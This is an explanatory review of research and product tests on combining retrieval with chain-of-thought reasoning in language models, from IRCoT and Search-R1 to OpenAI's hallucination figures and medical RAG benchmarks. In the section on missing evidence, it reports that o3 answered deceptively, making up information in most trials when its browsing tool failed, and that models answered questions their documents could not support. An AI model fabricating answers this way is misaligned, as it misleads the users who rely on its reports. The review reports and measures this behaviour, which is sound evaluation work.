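Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues built an early system of this kind, IRCoT, in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022). One of their example questions is in what country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. The ride's Wikipedia page does not give the country.

IRCoT starts with a keyword search on the question, which returns a few paragraphs, including one about the ride. The model reads them and writes one sentence of reasoning, that Mack Rides manufactured Lost Gravity. The software discards anything after the first sentence. It then uses that sentence as the next query and finds a paragraph about Mack Rides. The software adds this paragraph to the model's input, and the model writes that Mack Rides is a German company, and then the answer. The loop ends when a sentence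 contains the words "answer is", or after eight sentences.

The final answer comes from a new prompt, called the reader, rather than from the loop. The software gives the reader the collected paragraphs, 15 at most, and it answers either directly or with CoT. Khot and colleagues could therefore vary the search and the reader separately. They tested an early GPT-3 model on 500 questions from each of four multi-hop sets. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for answers that share words with the expected one. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

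| Search and reader | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | IIRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No search, direct answer | 41.0 | 38.5 | 19.0 | 40.9 |
| No search, CoT | 47.5 | 41.2 | 25.2 | 52.1 |
| One search, direct answer | 50.7 | 46.4 | 20.4 | 40.1 |
| One search, CoT | 53.6 | 54.8 | 29.4 | 49.8 |
| Interleaved search, direct answer | 60.6 | 63.5 | 36.0 | 47.9 |
| Interleaved search, CoT | 60.7 | 68.0 | 36.5 | 49.9 |
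| Interaction if "both" means one search and CoT | −3.6 | +5.7 | +2.8 | −1.5 |
| Interaction if "both" means interleaved search and CoT | +3.5 | +18.9 | +9.9 | −1.4 |

With a single search, the interactions are small and vary in sign, like most of those in earlier sections. When the reasoning also directs the search, the joint gain is clearly larger than the sum of the separate gains on 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. The +3.5 on HotpotQA is within the noise for a test of this size.

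Most of the benefit came from finding better evidence. Interleaving raised the share of necessary paragraphs retrieved by 11 to 23 points over a single search. CoT improved the reader's score by 2.9 to 9.7 points when it worked from the results of a single search, but by only 0.1 to 4.5 points when it worked from the paragraphs found by interleaving.

The results for Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, show more clearly that CoT can improve retrieval even when it makes the model a worse reader. CoT lowered the model's scores as a reader in every comparison that Khot and colleagues report, by 1 to 11 points. But with a direct-answer reader, interleaved search, which draws its queries from the model's reasoning, still beat a single search by 9.4 points on HotpotQA and 15.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

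On IIRC, interleaving found many more of the necessary paragraphs but barely changed the answers. Khot and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's parameters already contained the relevant facts, since it scored 52.1 without search. Even without search, though, the model was given the main passage that comes with each IIRC question.

The search results also corrected the reasoning. For one MuSiQue question, GPT-3 had to find when the governorship ended in the city where the pope who wrote the letter *Sacerdotii Nostri Primordia* died. Without documents, it named the wrong pope. With one search, it correctly named John XXIII but wrote that he died in Rome and answered 1870. With interleaved search, it wrote that he died in Vatican City and gave the expected answer, 1952. Khot and colleagues checked by hand the reasoning for 40 questions from each dataset. Compared with one search, interleaving reduced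 the number of chains with a factual error by 50% on HotpotQA and 40% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

### Revising a draft one step at a time

IRCoT searches before each new sentence. In *RAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the model writes its whole chain of thought first and then corrects it. The software searches for text related to the task and the first step, and the model revises that step using the results. The software then adds the second step, searches with the task, the revised first step and the new one, and has the model revise again. This continues to the end of the chain.

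In one test on Minecraft planning tasks, GPT-3.5 wrote that a crafting table needs four blocks of wood, when it needs four planks. A search for the final item in a plan tends to miss such details about intermediate items, but a search for each step can find them.

The table shows the share of problems solved. Python scores are averages over four problem sets, with one attempt per problem, and Minecraft scores are the share of plans that worked in a simulator. GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. The interactions are calculated from the published scores.

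| Task and model | Neither (%) | Retrieval only (%) | CoT only (%) | RAT (%) | Interaction (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python, GPT-3.5 | 53.6 | 51.9 | 48.0 | 58.5 | +12 |
| Python, GPT-4 | 59.5 | 60.9 | 58.1 | 67.6 | +8 |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 65.9 | 61.8 | 63.8 | 71.4 | +12 |
| GSM-Hard, GPT-3.5 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 44.7 | 67.3 | +23 |
| Minecraft, GPT-4 | 19.3 | 31.0 | 49.3 | 76.7 | +16 |

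These interactions are large, but only RAT gives the model several chances to revise its work. This difference is a serious concern for the mathematics results, where the model retrieved from a set of programming notebooks. Ordinary retrieval from those notebooks lowered accuracy on GSM8K, and it is hard to see which missing facts they could have supplied, so much of RAT's improvement may have come from rereading and revising each step. A version that revises every step without retrieved text would show how much revision contributes, but neither of the two ablations includes one.

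Both ablations compare ways of searching on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. In the first, GPT-3.5 solved 50.6% of the problems when the query was the problem itself, 53.9% when it was the whole chain of thought, and 59.2% when it searched step by step. In the second, a version that retrieved for the whole chain at once reached 57.3%. The two versions that retrieved once for the whole chain have similar descriptions but scored 3.4 points apart, so the advantage of searching step by step is somewhere between about three and nine problems.

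### Rewarding a model for answers it reaches by searching

IRCoT and RAT relied on prompts to get models to search, but developers have since turned to training. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to search.

The prompt tells the model to reason whenever it gets new information, and to write a query between two markers if it lacks some knowledge. When the closing marker appears, the software pauses the model, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserts the top three passages. The model then continues, and can search again, until it answers or runs out of permitted actions. Training maximizes

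$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The reward $r$ is 1 if the final answer to question $x$ exactly matches the expected one and 0 otherwise. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes moving too far from the original model. There is no separate reward for a good query or a sound step, so the model learns to write them only to the extent that they lead to right answers.

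Each attempt mixes the model's words with retrieved passages. Training excludes the passages' tokens because the model did not write them. When Jin and colleagues included those tokens, the average score over seven question sets fell from 43.1% to 34.3%. They also found that the model first cut filler from its answers, then, after about 100 training steps, began to search more often and answer more questions correctly.

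Jin and colleagues also trained models on the same questions to reason and answer without a search engine. This allows a comparison close to a two-by-two design, with trained reasoning in place of CoT prompting. It helps separate the effect of pairing reasoning with search from the effect of training. The scores are for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Questions | Neither (%) | One search, untrained (%) | Trained to reason (%) | Trained to reason and search (%) | Interaction (points) |
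| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 13.4 | 34.9 | 27.0 | 39.3 | −9.2 |
| TriviaQA | 40.8 | 58.5 | 53.7 | 61.0 | −10.4 |
| PopQA | 14.0 | 39.2 | 19.9 | 39.7 | −5.4 |
| HotpotQA | 18.3 | 29.9 | 23.7 | 37.0 | +1.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 25.0 | 23.5 | 29.2 | 41.4 | +13.7 |
| MuSiQue | 3.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 14.6 | +4.7 |
| Bamboogle | 12.0 | 20.8 | 29.3 | 36.8 | −1.3 |
| Average | 18.1 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 38.5 | −0.9 |

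On average the two gains add, but the interaction differs by type of question. The first three sets consist mostly of questions about a single fact, and there the gains overlap, as in the "either suffices" model. The last four sets are multi-hop, and three of them have a positive interaction. The exception, Bamboogle, has only 125 questions. When Jin and colleagues started from the base model, before any instruction training, all four multi-hop interactions were positive, between about 5 and 12 points.

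Without training, interleaved search did worse than a single search. IRCoT averaged 23.9% and Search-o1, another prompted system, averaged 20.6%, compared with 30.4% for ordinary RAG. Khot and colleagues had found that interleaved search did better than a single search with GPT-3 and Flan-T5, so the benefit of prompted interleaving depends on the model and the setup.

The scores in both trained columns of the table are probably higher partly because those models learned the expected answer format. Exact matching gives no credit for a correct answer with extra words around it. Prompting the 3-billion-parameter model to use CoT cut its TriviaQA score from 28.8% to 3.2%, a drop too large for bad reasoning alone to explain, so the CoT-only scores can't be used to measure reasoning here.

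The comparison also lacks a model trained in the same way to answer after one fixed search, so it is unclear how much of the 8.1-point lead over ordinary RAG comes from choosing the queries and how much from learning to read passages and phrase answers. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm also makes a large difference. Using a different one with the same questions and search engine lowered the base model's average from 43.1% to 35.0%.

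### Facts that take persistence to find

Wikipedia questions like these are easy for a current system with web access. OpenAI released BrowseComp in 2025 to test harder searches. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are easy to check, but finding them may require an agent to go through tens or hundreds of websites, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025). GPT-4o with browsing already scored close to the maximum on SimpleQA, an older and easier benchmark.

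Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* gives the launch scores for BrowseComp. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 scored near zero even with browsing. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, reached almost 10% without a browser. Deep Research, an OpenAI agent trained to browse persistently and reason about what it finds, reached 51.5%. People solved 29.2% of the questions within two hours.

If we treat these scores as a two-by-two design, the interaction is about +42 points, by far the largest in any of these comparisons. That figure is inflated because Deep Research differs from the others in its training as well as in having both abilities, and its training covered tasks like those in BrowseComp. Testing o1 with an ordinary browser would separate the effect of combining the two abilities from the effect of the training.

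The other problem is how OpenAI selected the questions. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that the question writers confirmed that ChatGPT could not solve them, with or without browsing, so the near-zero scores for browsing alone are partly a result of the selection. The writers also removed questions that an early version of Deep Research could solve. This would have lowered the joint score too, but by less if the released version was much better.

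All of these models are now obsolete, so their launch scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. More recent rankings are no better for measuring the interaction between reasoning and retrieval. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard, updated in May 2026, lists base models alongside models with browsing, but two entries that differ in browsing usually differ in many other ways.

### Choosing when to search

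A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so searching after every sentence is slow and mostly pointless. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that searches only when the reasoning seems to need it. A small classifier divides the text into steps averaging about 127 tokens. After each step, the system calculates an uncertainty score from three signals: the model's stated confidence, how well the collection covers the names in the step, and, at critical steps, whether three alternative continuations agree. A second small network uses the score and the search history to decide whether to search.

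In one example, the question is who directed the Best Picture winner from the year the Berlin Wall came down. The model wrote that the wall fell in 1989 and was confident about it, so the system did not search. It was less confident that the film was *Driving Miss Daisy*, so the system searched to check. A second search found the director. IRCoT made four searches on the same question, some for facts the model already knew.

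Guo and colleagues report that searching helped with names that appeared in fewer than 100 documents and with facts that connect two parts of a question. In 73% of the successful cases, the search came when the model was about to check something, with a phrase such as "let me verify". The advantage over IRCoT grew from 3.2 F1 points on two-hop questions to 8.4 on four-hop questions.

Searching could also do harm. In 31% of the failures, the new passages arrived while the model was still exploring possible strategies, and in another 18% they contradicted well-grounded reasoning. This is interference again, but here the timing of the documents causes it. A passage that would help with a later step may commit the model to one approach too early.

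The evidence on timing is partly correlational. When the system answered correctly, its searches clustered at around 20% and 50% of the way through the reasoning, and when it failed, they were spread more evenly. Hard questions could cause both the scattered searches and the wrong answers. A more convincing test replaced the uncertainty score with random timing while keeping the average number of searches at 1.8. On MuSiQue, with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, F1 fell from 71.2 to 62.7.

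### Following links between pages

How the documents are organized also affects how much stepwise searching helps. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM-Wiki, in which a language model rewrites the source documents as linked wiki pages. To answer a question, the model can search the wiki, read pages, follow links and search again, with up to 15 tool calls.

One example is the question of which of two films, *The Gamecock* or *Monster A Go-Go*, has the older director. A single search tends to find the pages about the films but miss the directors' biographies, which share little wording with the question. A model that can follow links can go from each film to its director and then to the director's date of birth.

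In one ablation, the model could search only once, read the top pages and answer. F1 fell by 11.7 points on HotpotQA, 13.8 on MuSiQue and 12.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Another ablation kept the stepwise searching but replaced the wiki with ordinary passages. A standard RAG baseline has neither links nor stepwise searching, so comparing it with the full system and the two ablations gives an approximate two-by-two test of those features.

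| Questions | Ordinary passages, one search | Wiki, one search | Ordinary passages, stepwise | Wiki, stepwise | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 76.4 | 72.2 | 77.8 | 83.9 | +10.3 |
| MuSiQue | 61.1 | 60.1 | 66.9 | 73.9 | +8.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 81.5 | 78.9 | 84.4 | 91.1 | +9.3 |

The wiki was slightly worse than ordinary passages when the model could search only once, but 6 to 7 points better when it could work step by step. Changing the scoring scale would not remove this reversal. The evidence is only approximate, though, because the baseline in the first column uses a different search method from the wiki.

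LLM-Wiki's advantage shrinks or disappears when one document is enough. On AuthTrace, a set of questions about the works of Chinese prose writers, it scored 76.0% on single-document questions, compared with 78.3% for the best rival. On questions that needed four or more documents, it led 55.4% to 46.5%. All three multi-hop tests also used small collections, made up of the paragraphs that came with 500 questions. Ming and colleagues expect choosing the right pages to become harder as a wiki grows to tens of thousands of pages.

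### Retrieving reasoning instead of facts

A system can also store reasoning and retrieve it later. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* did this with a single search per problem, so the model did not choose its own queries. The most striking results were on the 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, where retrieving chunks of other models' reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 86.7% to 91.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 53.3% to 80.0%.

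GPT-5 solved three more problems with stored reasoning, but it reached the same 91.7% with text retrieved from GitHub, the code-sharing site. It solved one more problem, reaching 93.3%, when a small model had first rewritten the stored reasoning as lists of likely mistakes.

The gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash is much larger, and no general collection took the model past 60.0%. This may be partly because retrieved reasoning helps the model finish within the experiment's limit of about 16,000 tokens per answer. On one problem, all eight of the model's unaided attempts broke off before reaching an answer. With rewritten reasoning in the prompt, it solved the problem in seven of eight attempts. If such cases were common, the retrieved text mainly saved the model some of its own reasoning, and a higher limit would reduce the gain.

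### Whether the gain is only extra effort

Systems that alternate between reasoning and searching usually make more searches and generate more text than a single-search system, so their higher scores might come from the extra searches and text. This objection applies most strongly to RAT, because it calls the model again for every step. It also applies to Search-R1, which can retrieve three new passages with each search, while the RAG baseline retrieves three in total.

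Khot and colleagues controlled for part of this. They capped both the single search and the interleaved one at 15 paragraphs, and chose the best number for the single search on separate questions. The better answers therefore did not come simply from giving the reader more text. But IRCoT calls the model once for every sentence, and the single-search baseline was not given the same number of calls. With them, it could have answered several times and taken a vote, a method that had beaten ReAct on HotpotQA.

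In LLM-Wiki, a model that could search ordinary passages repeatedly beat a single search by only 1.4 to 5.8 points. Allowing more calls therefore did not produce the full gain on its own, although the model may have made fewer calls when it had no links to follow.

Guo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. The table shows their results on MuSiQue with the 32-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Searches per question | Reasoning tokens | F1 |
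| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 0 | 8,432 | 48.7 |
| One search at the start | 1.0 | 9,156 | 59.4 |
| IRCoT | 3.4 | 11,284 | 65.4 |
| Search-R1 | 2.4 | 10,102 | 66.8 |
| Adaptive system, random timing | 1.8 | not given | 62.7 |
| Adaptive system | 1.8 | 9,489 | 71.2 |

The adaptive system beat IRCoT with about half as many searches and 16% fewer tokens. It scored 11.8 points higher than the single-search system while using only 4% more reasoning tokens. When its searches were timed at random, the lead was 3.3 points, which roughly estimates what the extra searches and the system's other features contributed. The remaining 8.5 points came from searching at the right moments.

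The comparison with IRCoT is less reliable than the one with random timing. Guo and colleagues describe IRCoT as searching after every sentence, but a chain of 11,000 tokens would then need hundreds of searches rather than the reported 3.4, so their version must have worked differently. They also trained the adaptive system on questions from the benchmark itself. When they trained it on HotpotQA instead, its F1 on MuSiQue was 68.9, still well above random timing. The token counts leave out the text the model reads, which a system may have to send again after each search.

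Good retrieval can also reduce the total cost of answering a question. With the best rewritten reasoning for each benchmark, GPT-5's average accuracy on mathematics, science and programming rose from 76.1% to 80.5%, while its cost per question fell from 1.22 to 1.04 cents. The retrieved text made the prompt longer, but the model wrote less. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became more accurate, but its cost rose.

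How far retrieving more passages can replace better queries probably depends on the question. In the financial tests by Nolasque and colleagues, a single-call system improved greatly when it retrieved more items, because the question already indicated what to look for. In the roller coaster example, a longer list of results for "Lost Gravity" may never include the page on Mack Rides. An experiment could test this by giving the single search as many passages as the stepwise system reads in total, then comparing the two systems separately on questions that name everything the search needs and on questions that do not.

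## Commercial products and professional use

Commercial assistants usually search and reason in the same reply, and outside testers often cannot switch either one off. Few tests of these products therefore cover all four conditions (search alone, reasoning alone, both, and neither). Tests of the finished product do measure how often it makes errors, which matters more to its users than how search and reasoning interact.

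### OpenAI's error rates with and without browsing

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) comes close to a two-by-two test of reasoning and web browsing. GPT-5 launched with a fast model (gpt-5-main), a reasoning model (gpt-5-thinking) and a router that chose between them. OpenAI tested both models and some older ones on prompts that call for long factual answers. The LongFact prompts are about concepts or specific objects, such as people and places, and the FActScore prompts are for biographies. The reasoning model o3 listed the claims in each answer and checked them on the web. The table shows the percentage of false claims, taken from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

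| Model | Browsing | LongFact, concepts (%) | LongFact, objects (%) | FActScore (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-main | off | 0.8 | 1.3 | 6.9 |
| gpt-5-main | on | not given | not given | not given |
| gpt-5-thinking | off | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | on | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| o3 | off | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |
| o3 | on | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | off | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.6 |

There is no result for the fast model, gpt-5-main, with browsing, but the other three conditions limit what the interaction could be. On FActScore, browsing lowered the error rate of the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, by 2.7 points. The gains would be additive if browsing also lowered gpt-5-main's rate by 2.7 points, to 4.2%. A larger reduction would mean that the gains overlap. Browsing removed about three-quarters of gpt-5-thinking's errors and of o3's. If it did the same for gpt-5-main, the interaction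 would be between −2 and −3 points.

Even a complete table would compare two models, not one model with reasoning on and off, which can be misleading. In the older pair, o3 without browsing made about four times as many errors on FActScore as GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. With browsing, o3 only matched GPT-4o without browsing. The reasoning version of GPT-5, which OpenAI also trained specifically to invent fewer facts, did much better than o3, so reasoning alone is unlikely to explain the gap between o3 and GPT-4o.

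Other results in the card are for models either with browsing or without it, but not both. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of questions correctly and gpt-5-main 46%. For prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that, with browsing, 4.5% of the reasoning model's claims were wrong, compared with 9.6% of the fast model's. The automated grader agreed with human checkers about 75% of the time. OpenAI found that the grader was often right when they disagreed, but the comparison between models is still more reliable than the rates themselves.

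The benefit of browsing depends heavily on what people ask for. Without internet access, GPT-5 got about 1% of its LongFact claims wrong, but Human Progress, quoting *Nature*, reports that it got 39% of academic citations wrong. Citations, like medical codes, are hard to work out from knowledge of the subject.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports results only with reasoning at its maximum, so it has no results without reasoning, either with or without search. Search raised the share of ChatGPT answers with no errors from 87.3% to 91.2% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and from 88.0% to 93.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a larger gain for the newer model. The older model gained more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, where search and a Python tool together added 17.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 11.0 for GPT-5.2. A stronger model may search better but also need search less,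 and which effect is larger can differ by task.

These figures count whole answers, which makes them look worse than rates based on single claims. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, with browsing, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong in five areas, including law, finance and news. If each answer contains seven independent claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, about 7% of answers will contain an error.

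According to VentureBeat, GPT-5.3 Instant reduced hallucinations relative to an earlier version by 26.8% with web search and 19.7% without it, on questions in areas such as medicine, law and finance. Without the starting rates, these reductions don't show how much search itself contributed. OpenAI also describes the model as better at balancing web results with its own knowledge, so the larger reduction with search may come from better use of the results.

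### When the evidence is missing

A product also needs to handle searches that fail. OpenAI tested this by making every call to the browsing tool return an error. o3 responded deceptively, for example by making up information, 61% of the time, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking and 9.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Strict format instructions can make a model more likely to answer when it lacks the information it needs. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, GPT-5.2 Thinking still gave an answer 54% of the time. That rose to 88.8% when the prompt had strict output requirements, such as replying only with an integer.

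Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested how commercial RAG services behave when the documents lack the answer. They took 1,000 short factual questions from a checked version of SimpleQA, collected one web document for each and uploaded the same collection to three services. For 18 questions, no document in the collection turned out to contain the answer. They kept these as "canaries", questions that a service should decline if it answers only from its documents. They asked every question three times.

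| Service and model | Correct (%) | Declined (%) | Correct when it answered (%) | Canaries answered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | 94.8 | 3.3 | 98.0 | 22.2 |
| Google, Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8 | 0.2 | 97.0 | 98.1 |
| CustomGPT.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6 | 11.1 | 97.5 | 16.7 |
| No retrieval, GPT-5.4 | 28.6 | 16.0 | 34.0 | not applicable |

The three services were almost equally accurate when they answered, but Google's answered 53 of its 54 canary trials. Thirty-three of those answers were correct, presumably because the model used its parametric knowledge. The other 20 were wrong, an error rate of 38%, compared with about 2% on the other questions. Canaries made up less than 2% of the test but accounted for over a fifth of the Google service's wrong answers. The error rate could be much higher on a company's private files, because the model has little relevant knowledge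 of them, but Do Rosario and colleagues did not test this.

All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, whose service answered the fewest canaries. They disclose this affiliation, used judges that did not know which service had written each answer, and released their logs. Their product did not come first on their main score. Its apparent lead over OpenAI's service on canaries means little because, counted by question, it answered three and OpenAI's answered four. Its gap with Google's service is far too large to be due to chance.

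Their scoring rule favors services that decline to answer. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four and declining scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 80%. Answering a canary also loses four points, even if the answer is true. The canary penalty accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the OpenAI and Google services. It makes sense for a company that wants answers only from its own documents, but less sense for someone who wants the right answer from any source.

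Caution also led CustomGPT.ai's service to decline 289 times on questions that its documents could answer, nearly 10% of the trials with such questions. In 258 of these cases, its search had returned no sources. Declining was sensible when the search found nothing, but this happened too often.

Do Rosario and colleagues turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting in every test condition. Retrieval raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 28.6% to 94.8%, so reasoning could add at most 5.2 points on top of retrieval. Without web access, GPT-5's reasoning model scored nine points higher than its fast model on the original SimpleQA. If reasoning helped GPT-5.4 by the same amount without documents, the combined gain from retrieval and reasoning would be at least about four points smaller than the sum of their separate gains.

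Reasoning could also change how often these services answer canaries, but the direction is hard to predict. In the Minecraft tests, reasoning made one model much better at reporting that its documents lacked the answer and made another worse.

### Wrong answers with sources attached

The CustomGPT.ai and Google services gave 64 and 70 wrong answers outside the canary set, respectively, in about 3,000 trials each. At least 98% of these answers had retrieved text attached, but the logs do not show whether that text contained the right answer. An answer with a visible source can therefore still be wrong, though an error rate of about 2% is low.

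That rate comes from short questions, nearly all of which had a document that contained the answer. Legal research is much harder. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of them, less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it, so these figures can include correct answers with bad citations.

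Those products are now two years out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the difficulty the study identified remains. A search can return a real case that resembles the question but comes from the wrong jurisdiction, or one that a later court has overruled. Working out whether the case still applies takes legal reasoning as well as a good search.

### Whether strong models need retrieval less in medicine

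Retrieval should add little to strong models if they already know most of what is in the documents. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 449 multiple-choice questions written for cardiologists preparing for board exams. With retrieval, the models could draw on 123 guidelines and textbook documents. The table shows seven of the models, and its last column is calculated from the scores.

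| Model | Without retrieval (%) | With retrieval (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9 | 88.1 | +1.2 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 84.9 | +4.0 | 21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6 | 86.0 | +9.4 | 40 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 73.7 | 78.0 | +4.3 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0 | 72.6 | +23.6 | 46 |
| Cohere Command | 32.3 | 50.6 | +18.3 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 57.5 | +32.6 | 43 |

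The weakest models gained the most points, partly because they had more errors to fix. The share of errors removed was about the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B. It was less than half as large for Mistral Large 2 as for Claude, even though Mistral's starting score was slightly lower. Part of Llama's gain came from correcting its tendency to choose answer A when it had no documents.

DeepSeek R1 gained least on both measures. It is a reasoning model, so it may already recover some of the facts that retrieval would otherwise supply, as the "either suffices" model predicts. But R1 also differs from the others in size and training, the same problem as in the anesthesiology comparison. Testing the conventional DeepSeek model that R1 is based on would help separate these explanations. The models also wrote their own search queries, so some may have gained more because they searched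 better.

Tarabanis and colleagues also tested one commercial product, OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions for health professionals. It scored 81.3%, about the same as GPT-4o without retrieval. All of these models are now old, and multiple-choice scores don't measure how well a service helps a doctor check its sources.

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, found different results for accuracy and hallucinations. They asked five models 50 open-ended questions about the German guideline for treating oral cavity cancer, with and without passages from the guideline. Claude Sonnet 5 compared each response with the guideline's answer, rated its accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged hallucinations.

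| Model | Change in accuracy (points out of 5) | Answers with a hallucination, without → with retrieval (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | +0.94 | 36 → 4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +0.86 | 64 → 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.72 | 58 → 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.36 | 26 → 2 |
| GPT-5 | +0.30 | 28 → 4 |

The accuracy gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were not statistically significant, and a ceiling effect may again have limited them, since GPT-5 already averaged about 4.2 out of 5. But hallucinations fell by 86–94% in every model. A hospital that tested only accuracy could therefore conclude that a strong model no longer needs retrieval, even though retrieval still removes most of its hallucinations.

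The size of that benefit is less certain than its direction. In an earlier round, human experts found hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers without the guideline, whereas the automated judge flagged 36%. The judge also treated the German guideline as the correct answer, so a model that followed another country's advice could lose marks. Answers with retrieval were shorter, averaging 264 words instead of 484, which left less room for mistakes, but a large reduction remained after Vollmer and colleagues adjusted for length.

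The study used an automated judge partly because its attempt to blind the human experts failed. Even with citations removed, the experts could tell which answers had used the guideline 98.5% of the time. Knowing this may have influenced their ratings. One product's average accuracy rating rose from 3.80 in the first round to 4.78 in the second. The automated judge may have detected the same cues.

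Reasoning did not vary within any model in these two studies. Felde, Buchkremer and colleagues (2026), in *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance*, used CoT prompts in every condition and varied retrieval. They found that larger models gained less from retrieved rheumatology guidelines, but they tested only ten patient cases. Two rheumatologists judged 9% of the responses unfit for clinical use. Some of these responses were based on earlier treatments that the patient had never received, an error that a guideline cannot correct because the treatment history is in the patient's record.

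### Measuring a product without its switches

A buyer can learn from tests like these how reliable a product was on a certain kind of question, but rarely why. The Google and CustomGPT.ai services differ in their search software, language model, instructions and rule for declining, and any of these could explain why Google's answered nearly every canary and CustomGPT.ai's answered few. The instructions are an unlikely explanation, because do Rosario and colleagues told the Google and OpenAI services to decline when the documents lacked an answer but could not give that instruction to CustomGPT.ai's, which still declined most often.

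Error rates from everyday use can be even more misleading. GPT-5's router sent harder questions to the reasoning model, so that model could have a higher error rate even if reasoning helped on every question. To compare the two models fairly, evaluators have to give them the same questions.

The most important failure to test for is answering questions that the company's own documents cannot answer, and a buyer can do this without knowing the cause. If a service declines 60 different questions of this kind, it probably answers fewer than 5% of such questions (with 95% confidence). The buyer should also include questions that the documents do answer, because a service that declines everything would pass the first test.

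Developers can more easily find the cause because they can test conditions that customers cannot. For example, OpenAI could have completed its FActScore table by running gpt-5-main with browsing.
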